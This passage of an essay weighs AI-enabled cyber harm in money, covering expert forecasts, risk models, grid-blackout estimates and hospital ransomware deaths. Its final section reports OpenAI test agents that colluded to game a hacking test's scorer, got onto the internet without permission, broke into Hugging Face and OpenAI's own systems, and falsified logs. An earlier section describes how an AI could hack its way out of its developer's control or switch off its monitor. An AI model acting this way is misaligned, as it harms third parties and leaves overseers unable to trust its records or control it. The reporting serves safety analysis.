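The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a larger project that covers many kinds of harm, regularly collects predictions from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the panel's ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. For several questions, forecasters considered two possible futures. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then.

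One question was about the losses from cyber-enabled crime that victims report to the FBI. These losses more than doubled between 2022 and 2025. Another was about an AI-related catastrophe, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts' median answers were as follows.

| Forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Losses reported to the FBI for 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
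| Losses for 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Losses for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Chance by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Forecast losses for 2031 are $24 billion, or 52%, higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. The difference is about 0.08% of current US output, close to Cowen's percentage for the world. It leaves out part of AI's effect, because criminals also have capable AI in the slow scenario. In the rapid scenario, experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more. Many expected most of the growth to come from deception, such as faked video and personalised messages, rather than from better hacking.

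The same change in AI progress makes a global catastrophe five times as likely by 2050, an increase of four percentage points. This forecast suggests a much larger difference between slow and rapid progress than the cybercrime forecast, in which rapid progress is about one and a half times as bad. Such a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of the world's population, or about 820 million people, so the increase in probability amounts to at least 33 million expected deaths. The question covers all AI-related catastrophes, and the panel didn't say how many would begin with a cyberattack.

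These probabilities are less trustworthy than the cybercrime figures. Forecasters can look up the FBI's past totals, but nobody has a track record of predicting global catastrophes, and people struggle to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. The panel was also divided, with some forecasters expecting smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

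LEAP also asked about smaller disasters, defined as AI-driven events that kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. If avoiding one death is worth $10 million, 50 deaths are equivalent to $500 million of damage, which is 1/200 of the $100 billion threshold. A single AI-driven crash or explosion could kill 50 people, so the 62% estimate is weak evidence about the chance of a very expensive event.

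### How SaferAI models the risk

People answering surveys like these give the final answer directly. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on managing AI risks, instead breaks the question into parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine types of cyberattack.

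1. Choose scenarios that together represent the main kinds of attack, each with its own attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose a measure of what AI can do. The team used scores on two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench.
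5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges, many times over, and combine them into a spread of possible yearly damage.

The core of the model is a multiplication:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Because the four quantities are multiplied together, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in damage. An increase of less than 5% in each would be enough to raise damage by 20%. If AI raised each by 20%, damage would rise by 107%. Reductions multiply too, so if defenders' own AI then halved the attackers' chance of success, nearly all of the 107% increase would disappear.

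In seven of the nine scenarios, the model estimated that the AI of 2025 increased the expected damage. All four quantities contributed, and none was consistently the most important. But the human evidence was thin, because nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for only one scenario. For the other eight, the team used language models to simulate experts, and one person checked the results. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the language models often predicted much smaller effects than the humans did, and the humans disagreed with one another more than they did about probabilities. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. It published them so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree, which is much the same reason Cowen gives for wanting numbers.

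The numbers don't have to be in dollars or percentages of GDP to be as exact as Cowen asks. SaferAI chose economic damage as its measure for cyberattacks, but it designed its method to cover loss of control as well, although it has tested it only on cyberattacks. Its example of a good quantitative rule comes from aviation, where American regulators require that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours.

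### The OECD's warning

On 4 December 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covered AI safety in its *Economic Outlook*. Its economists modelled several serious AI failures in the United States, according to 冯 (2026) in *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The scenarios ranged from the breakdown of an AI system inside commercial software to an AI-driven attack on critical infrastructure. The economists estimated that a single event would cost between $11 billion and $85 billion, or about 0.04% to 0.3% of American output. The top of that range exceeds 0.2% of output, the level at which some insurance scholars call a cyber event severe for the country it hits.

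These are losses per event, so they aren't directly comparable to Cowen's yearly figure. An $85 billion event every ten years would add an average of $8.5 billion a year.

The OECD was less sure about indirect losses. Past cyber incidents at banks have led customers to withdraw deposits and banks to lend less, which harms businesses that were not attacked. It is still unknown whether AI incidents would have the same effect. The OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, said at the launch that damage from an attack on even a local bank can spread far beyond it, according to Radiocor's *Ocse*, an Italian news agency report.

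In the same *Outlook*, the OECD raised its forecast for world growth in 2026 from 2.9% to 3.2%, partly because of investment in AI, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The OECD also estimated that wider use of AI could add between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points to yearly productivity growth. If the lower figure held for the whole world, the gain would be about $220 billion in the first year, more than twice the cost Cowen cited, and it would grow every year after that. Measured in money, the benefits of AI could therefore easily exceed the cost of the extra cybercrime.

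Some other economic risks from AI also look larger. In the Yicai article, a Bloomberg analyst describes a scenario in which American shares fall by 20% and data-centre construction stalls. World output would be 1.3% lower in the first year, a loss of about $1.6 trillion. That is nearly 19 times the cost of the OECD's most expensive AI failure, so a government that ranked AI risks purely by cost might give priority to the risk of a stock market fall.

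Totals like these don't show who bears the losses. In *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, Surnow expects the heaviest losses to fall on small firms and on firms outside the United States. Large companies can afford better security, and some received early access to Mythos, which they could use to find flaws in their own software. Only about fifty organisations had this access at first, and about 200 had it later. An attack that costs a large company a few million dollars may bankrupt a small one, but the closure hardly changes the national total.

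### Small averages and large tails

Most of these figures are either medians or expected values, and both can hide the worst outcomes. The median is the middle forecast, so it stays the same if the most pessimistic forecasters double their numbers. An expected value includes extreme outcomes, but it multiplies each one by its probability, and the product can be small.

Suppose that in any given year there is a 20% chance of a worm like WannaCry, costing $1 billion, a 5% chance of one like NotPetya, costing $10 billion, and a 2% chance of one that costs $100 billion. The expected yearly cost is:

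(0.20 × $1 billion) + (0.05 × $10 billion) + (0.02 × $100 billion) = $2.7 billion

This expected cost is about 0.002% of world output, and almost three-quarters of it comes from the least likely worm, which would cost $100 billion. If AI triples the chance of that worm and changes nothing else, the expected cost rises to $6.7 billion, which is still only 0.006% of world output. In 94 years out of 100, the $100 billion worm doesn't appear, and the year's losses are the same as they would have been without AI.

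The average is still a sensible guide for losses of this size, because the world could pay $100 billion and carry on, and insurers could spread the cost over many years. An average is much less useful when nobody would recover from the worst outcome, because there would be no later years over which to spread the loss. The forecasts of cyber costs mostly don't consider outcomes nearly that bad. The worst worm that Halstead and Righetti describe costs around $100 billion, and none of the OECD's scenarios costs more than $85 billion. These forecasts aren't evidence that larger disasters are unlikely, because they leave such disasters out.

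### Crime by people and takeover by AI

Human attackers, even with excellent AI, seem unlikely ever to do $1 trillion of damage a year for several years running. That would be about 0.9% of world output, and twice GovAI's estimate for all of today's cybercrime. Well before losses reached that level, victims would have strong reasons to spend far more on defence. Technology companies worth trillions of dollars depend on customers trusting their products, and they can search their own software for flaws with more computing power than most criminals have. Many other firms have neglected security because attacks cost them little, so they still have easy improvements to make. Criminals also need a working financial system to hold what they steal.

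This argument is weakest on speed. Surnow reports that the time between the public disclosure of a software flaw and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. Even well-funded defenders could lose a great deal while they catch up. But a bad year or two would not mean permanent losses of $1 trillion a year. Extra costs in the tens of billions of dollars, or perhaps $100 billion, seem much more plausible.

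Hardly any of this reasoning applies to an AI system that breaks into computers to escape human control. It wouldn't need to rob millions of people, because a single intrusion might be enough if it let the system copy itself to machines that its developers don't run, or switch off the software that monitors it. It would also have a reason to keep the damage small, since expensive attacks attract attention. So someone can consistently expect AI-enabled crime to remain a manageable cost while regarding hacking as one of the most important routes to an AI takeover. The two dangers also call for different precautions, since better fraud checks at banks would reduce the yearly cost of cybercrime but wouldn't stop an AI system from copying itself out of its developer's data centre.

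## A modelled blackout and ransomware in hospitals

If cybercrime rose by 20%, the extra cost would be about $100 billion a year. A cyberattack that left around 100 million Americans without electricity for a week would cost the same, according to GovAI's July 2026 report *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* Either cost equals 0.09% of world output. The extra crime would cost about $12 per person if spread over everyone on Earth, whereas the blackout would cost $1,000 for each person without power.

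Most people would find the blackout much worse. They may be overreacting to a dramatic event, or the $100 billion may leave out much of the harm, as the first of the three claims against the money measure implies. No cyberattack has caused a blackout on this scale, so researchers can only model the damage. But ransomware in hospitals is common, and economists have estimated how many patients it kills.

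### What a $100 billion blackout would take

GovAI calculates that this blackout would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a power grid so far. A comparison with the 2015 attack in Ukraine gives a similar figure. That attack, which Allianz Commercial (2026) describes as the first known power cut due to a cyberattack, caused about 1.4 million customer-hours of lost power, based on figures in Cyber Escalation Atlas' *Ukraine Power Grid Attack (2015)*. A week without power for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as much. The true multiple is probably somewhat lower, because one customer is often a whole household. Hurricane Ida's outage in Louisiana was about a ninetieth of the size of the modelled blackout.

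The report considers two ways of causing such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage important equipment, or set off a cascading failure and then keep the power from coming back. GovAI found no single technical problem that an attacker would only have to solve once. Organisation appears to be the constraint that would still stop an attacker who had overcome the others, because someone would have to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets.

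Few groups could cause a $100 billion blackout. The most capable states may already be able to, but the threat of retaliation seems to deter them outside a war, so GovAI is unsure whether better AI would make them more likely to attack. Less skilled groups would need a great deal of help, and an AI system that could provide it would probably pose more serious dangers in other areas. GovAI therefore advises against using the $100 billion blackout as the trigger for expensive precautions aimed at this one scenario. It thinks a $10 billion attack on the grid would be a more useful warning level because it looks qualitatively easier to carry out.

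The report mostly supports the sceptics about how likely such an attack is. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) also reported in March that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, although a senior energy official said that expanding the grid to keep up with AI was giving attackers more targets. But a shortage of organisation may not be a lasting obstacle, because a team of AI agents might be able to run a hundred operations at once, which ten criminals can't. If so, the constraint would weaken for many other crimes at the same time, which is roughly why GovAI expects greater dangers elsewhere first.

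### From a power cut to a sum of money

GovAI's figure works out at about $143 per person per day. Economists usually price an outage in two parts, as Oak Ridge National Laboratory does with a calculator that many American utilities use. The household part is what people would pay to avoid the outage, which reflects costs such as moving out, buying extra supplies or being unable to work from home. The business part is mainly lost production.

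Here too, measuring harm in money gives more weight to richer victims, because willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. The length of the outage also matters. Most people have some idea what they would pay to avoid an evening without electricity, but much less idea for a week in which water pumps, phone masts and pharmacies may stop working too.

The industrial security company Dragos and the consultancy Brattle put the damage from a blackout at nearly $39 million a day for every 100,000 customers, according to Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack*. At that rate, GovAI's blackout would cost about $137 billion if each customer represents two people, which is reasonably close to the earlier estimate.

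An older study by Lloyd's and Cambridge is much further from GovAI's estimate. In its scenario, hackers disable 50 of the almost 700 generators in the northeastern United States for about four days, at a cost of $243 billion, according to Fortune (2015). If they disable twice as many, the cost rises to $1 trillion. Insurance Journal reports that 93 million people lose power, so even the $243 billion scenario costs about $650 per person per day, more than four times GovAI's rate. At that rate of $650, GovAI's blackout would cost around $460 billion, or 0.4% of world output.

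The Lloyd's scenario also includes deaths, and interruptions to water and transport. If one in 10,000 of the people without power died, there would be 10,000 deaths. Valued at $10 million each, they would add $100 billion to GovAI's total, doubling it. The blackout would then cost 0.18% of world output, which still looks small.

In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) uses hurricanes to examine the common worry that a cyberattack on the grid would lead to widespread riots, and he again doubts that the fear matches the risk.

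### Why electricity matters more than its share of GDP

A failure can cost far more than the lost output of the industry that stops. Electricity producers in the United States have sales worth roughly 4% of GDP, about the same as the supermarket chain Walmart. The country produces about $30 trillion a year, or $580 billion a week, and 100 million people account for about $170 billion of that weekly output if they are typical. Losing 4% of that $170 billion would cost about $7 billion, a fourteenth of GovAI's estimate.

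This shortcut comes from a respectable source, a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. In an efficient economy, a small change in one sector's productivity changes total output by approximately:

percentage change in output = (sector's sales ÷ GDP) × percentage change in the sector's productivity

If electricity producers become 1% less productive, for example, GDP falls by about 0.04%. The theorem works because businesses keep buying electricity until one more unit is worth only what it costs. The price therefore measures the value of the last unit, and a small shortage cuts off only uses worth about that much, such as lighting an empty office corridor. A large shortage also cuts off uses worth far more than the price, such as pumping drinking water.

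*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) showed that Hulten's theorem, which economists have often applied to shocks of any size, can fail badly when the shock is large and the input is hard to replace. In an efficient economy, they argue, a large shock to electricity should do much more damage than a similar shock to Walmart, although the theorem treats the two as equal. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, they estimated a loss of 0.61% of world output after allowing for the rise in oil's share of GDP during the crisis, compared with 0.23% without that adjustment.

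*In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, welcomed their result. Its author had always been sceptical of reasoning from a sector's size, partly because the oil price had risen rapidly before almost all American recessions. Cowen later used the same blog to ask people to state their fears about AI as a share of GDP.

A small example shows how the theorem fails. Suppose that an economy depends on one critical input, *x*, which accounts for 2% of GDP, and that nobody can move workers from other industries to produce more of it. Total output, *Y*, is then:

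Y = [0.98 + 0.02 x^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1) ÷ s

Both *x* and *Y* start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how easily other things can replace the input. *s* is close to zero when nothing can replace it and very high when almost anything can.

If the input is cut by 90%, *x* is 0.1. When *s* is 0.5, *r* is −1 and *x^r* is 10. The bracket is then 0.98 + 0.2 = 1.18, and *Y* is 1 ÷ 1.18, or about 0.85, so output has fallen by 15%. When *s* is 0.2, *r* is −4 and *x^r* is 10,000. The bracket is then about 201 and *Y* is about 0.27, so output has fallen by 73%. An estimate based on the input's 2% share would put the fall at 2% × 90% = 1.8% in both cases.

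| How replaceable the input is | Fall in output after a 1% cut | After a 50% cut | After a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 0.02% | 1% | 1.8% |
| s = 0.5 | 0.02% | 2% | 15% |
| s = 0.2 | 0.02% | 6% | 73% |

When an input is cut by 1%, how replaceable it is makes almost no difference to the loss of output, which is Hulten's result. The rows differ much only when the shortage is large. Data from ordinary years, when shortages are small, therefore can't show which row describes an economy.

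The input's share of GDP also rises, because its price increases sharply as it becomes scarce. After the 90% cut, the share goes from 2% to 17% if *s* is 0.5, and to more than 99% if *s* is 0.2. The original 2% depended on the input being plentiful.

Baqaee and Farhi cite several studies of how businesses replace one input with another over the course of a boom or recession. The estimates of *s* in these studies are well below 1 and sometimes very close to zero. It is probably lower still in the first week of a blackout, when businesses have hardly any time to find alternatives.

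The same theory implies that an attack that shuts down a single company tends to do less damage than the company's sales suggest, because other firms in the industry can usually replace it. If ransomware closes a supermarket chain, its customers can mostly shop elsewhere. This may partly explain why expensive attacks on individual firms have had so little visible effect on national output.

### One week out of fifty-two

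These percentages describe how far production falls while the shortage lasts. If the shortage lasts one week, the loss as a share of the year's output is 52 times smaller. The 15% fall becomes 0.29%, and the 73% fall becomes 1.4%. Even if a country produced nothing for a week, it would lose only 1.9% of its yearly output, plus any later losses from lasting damage.

The loss from GovAI's blackout looks smaller with every step from the affected region to the world, and from a week to a year.

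| What the $100 billion is compared with | Percentage |
|---|---|
| One week's output of the people without power | 59% |
| One year's output of the people without power | 1.1% |
| One year's output of the United States | 0.33% |
| One year's output of the world | 0.09% |

The first row assumes that the people affected produce as much as the average American. Its figure falls between the 15% and the 73% in the example, which suggests that GovAI's estimate already allows for how hard electricity is to replace, so Baqaee and Farhi's argument doesn't justify raising the $100 billion. Their argument does pose a problem for anyone who dismisses an attack on the grid because electricity is a small part of the economy.

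Dividing annual output by 52 gives a fair estimate of the loss for much of what a week-long blackout interrupts. A furniture factory that closes for a week loses a week's production, some of which it may recover through overtime. But a patient who needs dialysis three times a week can't make up missed sessions next month. Hospital patients are the clearest example of people whose needs can't wait, and ransomware has repeatedly interrupted their care.

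### Deaths during attacks on American hospitals

In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2026), Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay studied what happens to patients when ransomware hits an American hospital. They compiled a list of attacks and linked it to claims from Medicare, the public health insurance that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. In an earlier version of the paper, they counted 74 attacks between 2016 and 2021, which affected 163 hospitals.

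The result was uncertain beforehand. Neprash, a health economist, explained on the health-policy podcast Tradeoffs (2023) that a lot of American medical care does nothing for patients' health. An attack that slightly reduced the care people received might therefore do them no harm.

The researchers couldn't simply compare patients who were in hospital during an attack with patients who had recently left. People who are still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker, with or without an attack. So the team compared four groups. At each hospital that suffered an attack, they took the patients who were there when it began and the patients whose stays in the previous five weeks had already ended. They then took the same two groups at hospitals in the same state, but in a different regional market, that had no attack at the time. The estimated effect on the death rate is:

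(present − already gone, at attacked hospitals) − (present − already gone, at other hospitals)

The second bracket measures how much sicker the remaining patients would have been anyway. This works only if hospitals do not send patients elsewhere in anticipation of an attack. In the paper's appendix, Neprash and colleagues found that nothing they checked about a hospital in the previous week, such as its death rate or number of admissions, predicted when an attack would come.

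They estimate that an attack raised the chance of dying in hospital by 1.27 percentage points for patients who were there when it began. The average chance was 3.74%, so this is an increase of 34%, or about one extra death for every 79 of these patients. As a check, they repeated the comparison using hospitals that would be attacked at least five weeks later, and found an increase of 1.40 points, or 38%.

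The estimated effect is large but imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first estimate runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points. Without the two biggest attacks, the estimate is 1.15 points and the interval just reaches zero, although the check using hospitals attacked later still gives a clear increase. In the earlier version of the paper, the first estimate was only 0.77 points. There is fairly good evidence that ransomware kills patients, but much weaker evidence about how many.

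The harm is also brief compared with the periods that economic statistics cover. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), hospital volume fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. McGlave and colleagues put the lost revenue at about $1.5 million for an average hospital, or 0.66% of its annual revenue. Someone who saw only the hospital's annual accounts could easily miss the attack.

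McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals absorbed nearly all the emergency visits that the hospital under attack lost, and Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients already in those nearby hospitals. As in the supermarket example, one hospital substituted for another, but with some strain. The American Hospital Association (2023) describes a study of a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021, during which two neighbouring emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases. Other hospitals were a much poorer substitute for patients already admitted to the hospital under attack.

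### The attack on Synnovis

In June 2024, ransomware hit almost all the computer systems of Synnovis, which provides blood tests and other laboratory services to hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Synnovis is a partnership between the laboratory firm SYNLAB and two hospital trusts, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas'. Doctors could still see patients, but many couldn't get test results.

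Synnovis's accounts put the cost of the attack at £32.7 million, according to Digital Health's *Cyber attack cost Synnovis estimated £32.7m in 2024* (2025). That was more than seven times the company's profit of £4.3 million the year before, but only about 0.001% of Britain's yearly output.

By late September, the two trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to provisional data in NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). In the second week alone, the trusts postponed 111 cancer treatments, and 46 donor organs went to other trusts, according to Digital Health's *Thousands of appointments postponed since Synnovis cyber attack* (2024). Almost four months after the attack, the blood transfusion systems were not fully restored, and the health service was still asking for type O blood donors.

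One patient died unexpectedly during the attack. BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) quotes the King's College trust as saying its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. The Health Service Journal counted nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack, of which 170 harmed patients. The harm was severe in one case, moderate in 14 and minor in the rest.

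An investigation like this can explain what went wrong for a particular patient, but only if somebody suspects the attack played a part. The American study can detect deaths that nobody connected with an attack, because it measures excess deaths, but it can't identify which patients ransomware killed. The one confirmed death in London is therefore a minimum. The American estimate is little help in estimating how many others there may have been, because the London attack hit Synnovis, a laboratory company, and the hospitals' own computers kept working.

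Synnovis had restored all its services by late autumn 2024, according to Synnovis (2025), but it took until November 2025 to tell the organisations whose data the hackers had taken. In June 2026, Scroxton (2026), in *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*, reported that another hospital trust had confirmed the theft of its patients' data. The £32.7 million is the attack's cost to Synnovis in 2024, so it excludes what patients lost when their records were stolen.

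### Putting a price on the deaths

In their working paper, the American researchers estimated that ransomware attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021, according to SecureWorld (2024). If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, those deaths cost $420 million to $670 million, or $2.6 million to $4.1 million for each of the 163 hospitals. Lost revenue was about $1.5 million per hospital, so counting it alone would miss roughly two-thirds of the combined cost. The published estimates of the effect are larger than the earlier ones, and if the number of deaths rises in proportion, there would be about 70 to 80 deaths.

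So the critics are right that financial losses undercount this harm, and the defenders of the money measure have a reasonable way to correct it. The correction can affect decisions such as whether a regulator should make hospitals keep better backups. If the regulator counts deaths as well as lost revenue, preventing an attack is worth around three times as much, and a rule that looked too expensive may be well worth its cost.

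Yet the correction barely changes the cost as a share of world output. Even the higher figure of $670 million is only $112 million a year, or 0.0001% of world output. Medicare covers only some patients, so the true number of deaths is probably higher, but even ten times as many deaths would bring the cost to only 0.001% of world output.

Valuing the confirmed death in London at $10 million, or about £8 million, adds roughly a quarter to the company's loss. Pricing each postponed appointment and procedure at £1,000, which is only a guess, adds another £12 million. The total is about £53 million, or 0.002% of British output.

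Pricing deaths in this way can also overstate the loss. McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, even though deaths in hospital went up. Chance may have hidden the increase. The attack may also have hastened the deaths of some patients who would have died within weeks anyway. A price of $10 million per death applies equally to a patient in their last month and a healthy 40-year-old. Some economists prefer to price the years of life lost, which would put a much lower price on these deaths, but whether that is better is a moral question.

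Another difficulty is that the value of a statistical life is based on very small risks, whereas the patients in the study faced an extra risk of death of about one in 79. Valuing each death at $10 million implies that each patient would have been willing to pay about $127,000 to avoid that risk, which is more than many of them could have afforded. The $10 million figure is still useful to a regulator choosing rules for thousands of hospitals, but it is less convincing as a description of the harm to a particular patient, who had no say in the risk and may not have known about it.

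A total also doesn't show who died. If the risk doubled for one group of patients and halved for another, the number of deaths could stay the same, and so could the cost assigned to them. In the earlier version of the paper, the increase in the death rate for Black patients already in hospital was about 2.2 percentage points, well above the estimates for patients as a whole.

The deaths would matter much more in an attack on many hospitals at once. Eling's model of such an attack measures lost output, so it doesn't appear to count the deaths themselves. Suppose 250,000 Medicare patients were in hospital when the attack began, and their risk of dying rose by the same 1.27 percentage points. About 3,200 of them would die because of the attack, which would add $32 billion to the cost, about five times Eling's lowest estimate of $6.2 billion. That is probably too low, because the study measured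 attacks in which neighbouring hospitals were still open to ambulances.

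## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

Ransomware in hospitals causes deaths that researchers can count, but some events cause hardly any loss. The second claim against measuring harm in money matters most for these events. It holds that cost is weak evidence of the harm an event made possible. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of this claim because it did little visible damage but persuaded one of its outside investigators that an AI takeover was much closer.

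Two long accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. One was a technical report by OpenAI. The other was *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### A hacking test that the agents tried to cheat

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what its models could do without them. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, did most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol,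 which OpenAI sells to the public in a more restricted form, also took part.

Some of the 898 tasks seem to have been impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of them have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, and more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

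OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues, who read the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had figured out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, a check that OpenAI had never implemented.

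This disagreement about motive matters for safety because an agent whose only goal is to get the answers has a reason to stop once it has them. These agents carried on after they had the answers.

The agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their assignment, but of the 533 that had spent at least four hours on the board, over 90% quickly joined in, often because they thought it would help the others. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would be useful to the group. Refusals seem to have been rare. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the investigators' report pointed to one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it.

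At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% succeeded, in what looked like small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents tried to fool the scorer rather than people, but people would read the same records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with the investigators' report, which describes false entries in transcripts that OpenAI gave them.

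The outside investigation had serious limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They couldn't run the main model involved, and there was so much material that they relied on AI models to read most of it. The model they used most, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. Some LessWrong commenters argued that nobody should call such a report independent. But OpenAI had little reason to make the incident look worse than it was, so the report is more likely to understate bad behaviour than to exaggerate it.

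### Ten weeks of warning signs

OpenAI's timeline starts two months before the attack, in ordinary training tasks that had nothing to do with hacking.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another in the shared software store | |
| 26 May | Got onto the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using the notes and the internet |
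| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | Staff traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, took the store offline and added protections |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
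| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Broke into OpenAI's own research computers | OpenAI followed up an alert and linked its agents to Hugging Face |

Time to detection, the gap between the start of unwanted behaviour and its discovery, depends here on which events are counted as the start and the discovery. OpenAI connected the agents to the attack 12 days after they returned to the internet on 8 July, but almost ten weeks after their first notes in May. Someone at OpenAI first saw an agent misusing the store only two weeks after those notes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI admits that its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the message board in early July.

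Hugging Face was much quicker, cutting the agents off after about two and a half days and reporting the intrusion to law enforcement. It then disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

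The company might have taken even longer to find out if its agents had not also attacked OpenAI itself. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control over part of its research computing, which set off the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. In one test run that day, agents based on a different unreleased model picked up access that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI then stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July it believed it had shut down the whole family of research models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

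### Two records of the same break-in

There seems to be no published estimate of the financial damage, and there are few of the usual losses to count. Nobody paid a ransom, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data. The agents also ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private collections of code. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the intrusion reached further than the five datasets, so the direct loss is uncertain.

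Most of the cost probably came from responding to the break-in. As part of that response, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI services, which OpenAI provided free, to analyse what the agents had done. Lawyers, consultants, rebuilt systems and everything else might have brought the total to $100 million, though that is a guess and probably a high one. Even $100 million would be 1% of the usual estimate for NotPetya, or about 0.00009% of world output, and far too little to qualify for Johansmeyer's list of cyber catastrophes.

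OpenAI's biggest cost may have been the loss of the research model, which it stopped training and running on 25 July. An assessor would have to decide whether to count this as damage from the attack or as a precaution. If it counts as damage, a company that shuts down a dangerous model records a larger loss than one that keeps using it, which can make the more careful company look worse.

A safety investigator would record quite different things about the same events.

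| What happened | What a loss assessor would record | What a safety investigator would record |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Nothing beyond the damage they did | How readily agents with separate tasks copy one another's bad behaviour |
| Agents falsified some records | Extra hours for the investigators | Whether people can trust the logs they use to supervise AI |
| OpenAI staff let a test continue in June | Nothing, unless a court finds negligence | A chance to stop the agents two weeks before the attack |
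| Later agents reused access left by earlier ones | The cost of another clean-up | Shutting down one group of agents may not end an intrusion |
| OpenAI stopped using the model | Possibly the largest loss | Evidence that the developer could still shut it down |

OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed on seven questions about such things as the agents' reasoning, cooperation and attempts at concealment, but none about cost. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR recommends that companies routinely log such incidents and ask what motives drove the worst ones and how training produced those motives. Companies could not answer either question from a loss figure, however accurate. So the second claim is right to the extent that the money figure leaves out almost everything that made the incident alarming. Whether the alarm is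 justified depends on how likely the same behaviour is to cause serious harm.

### Similar break-ins at other companies

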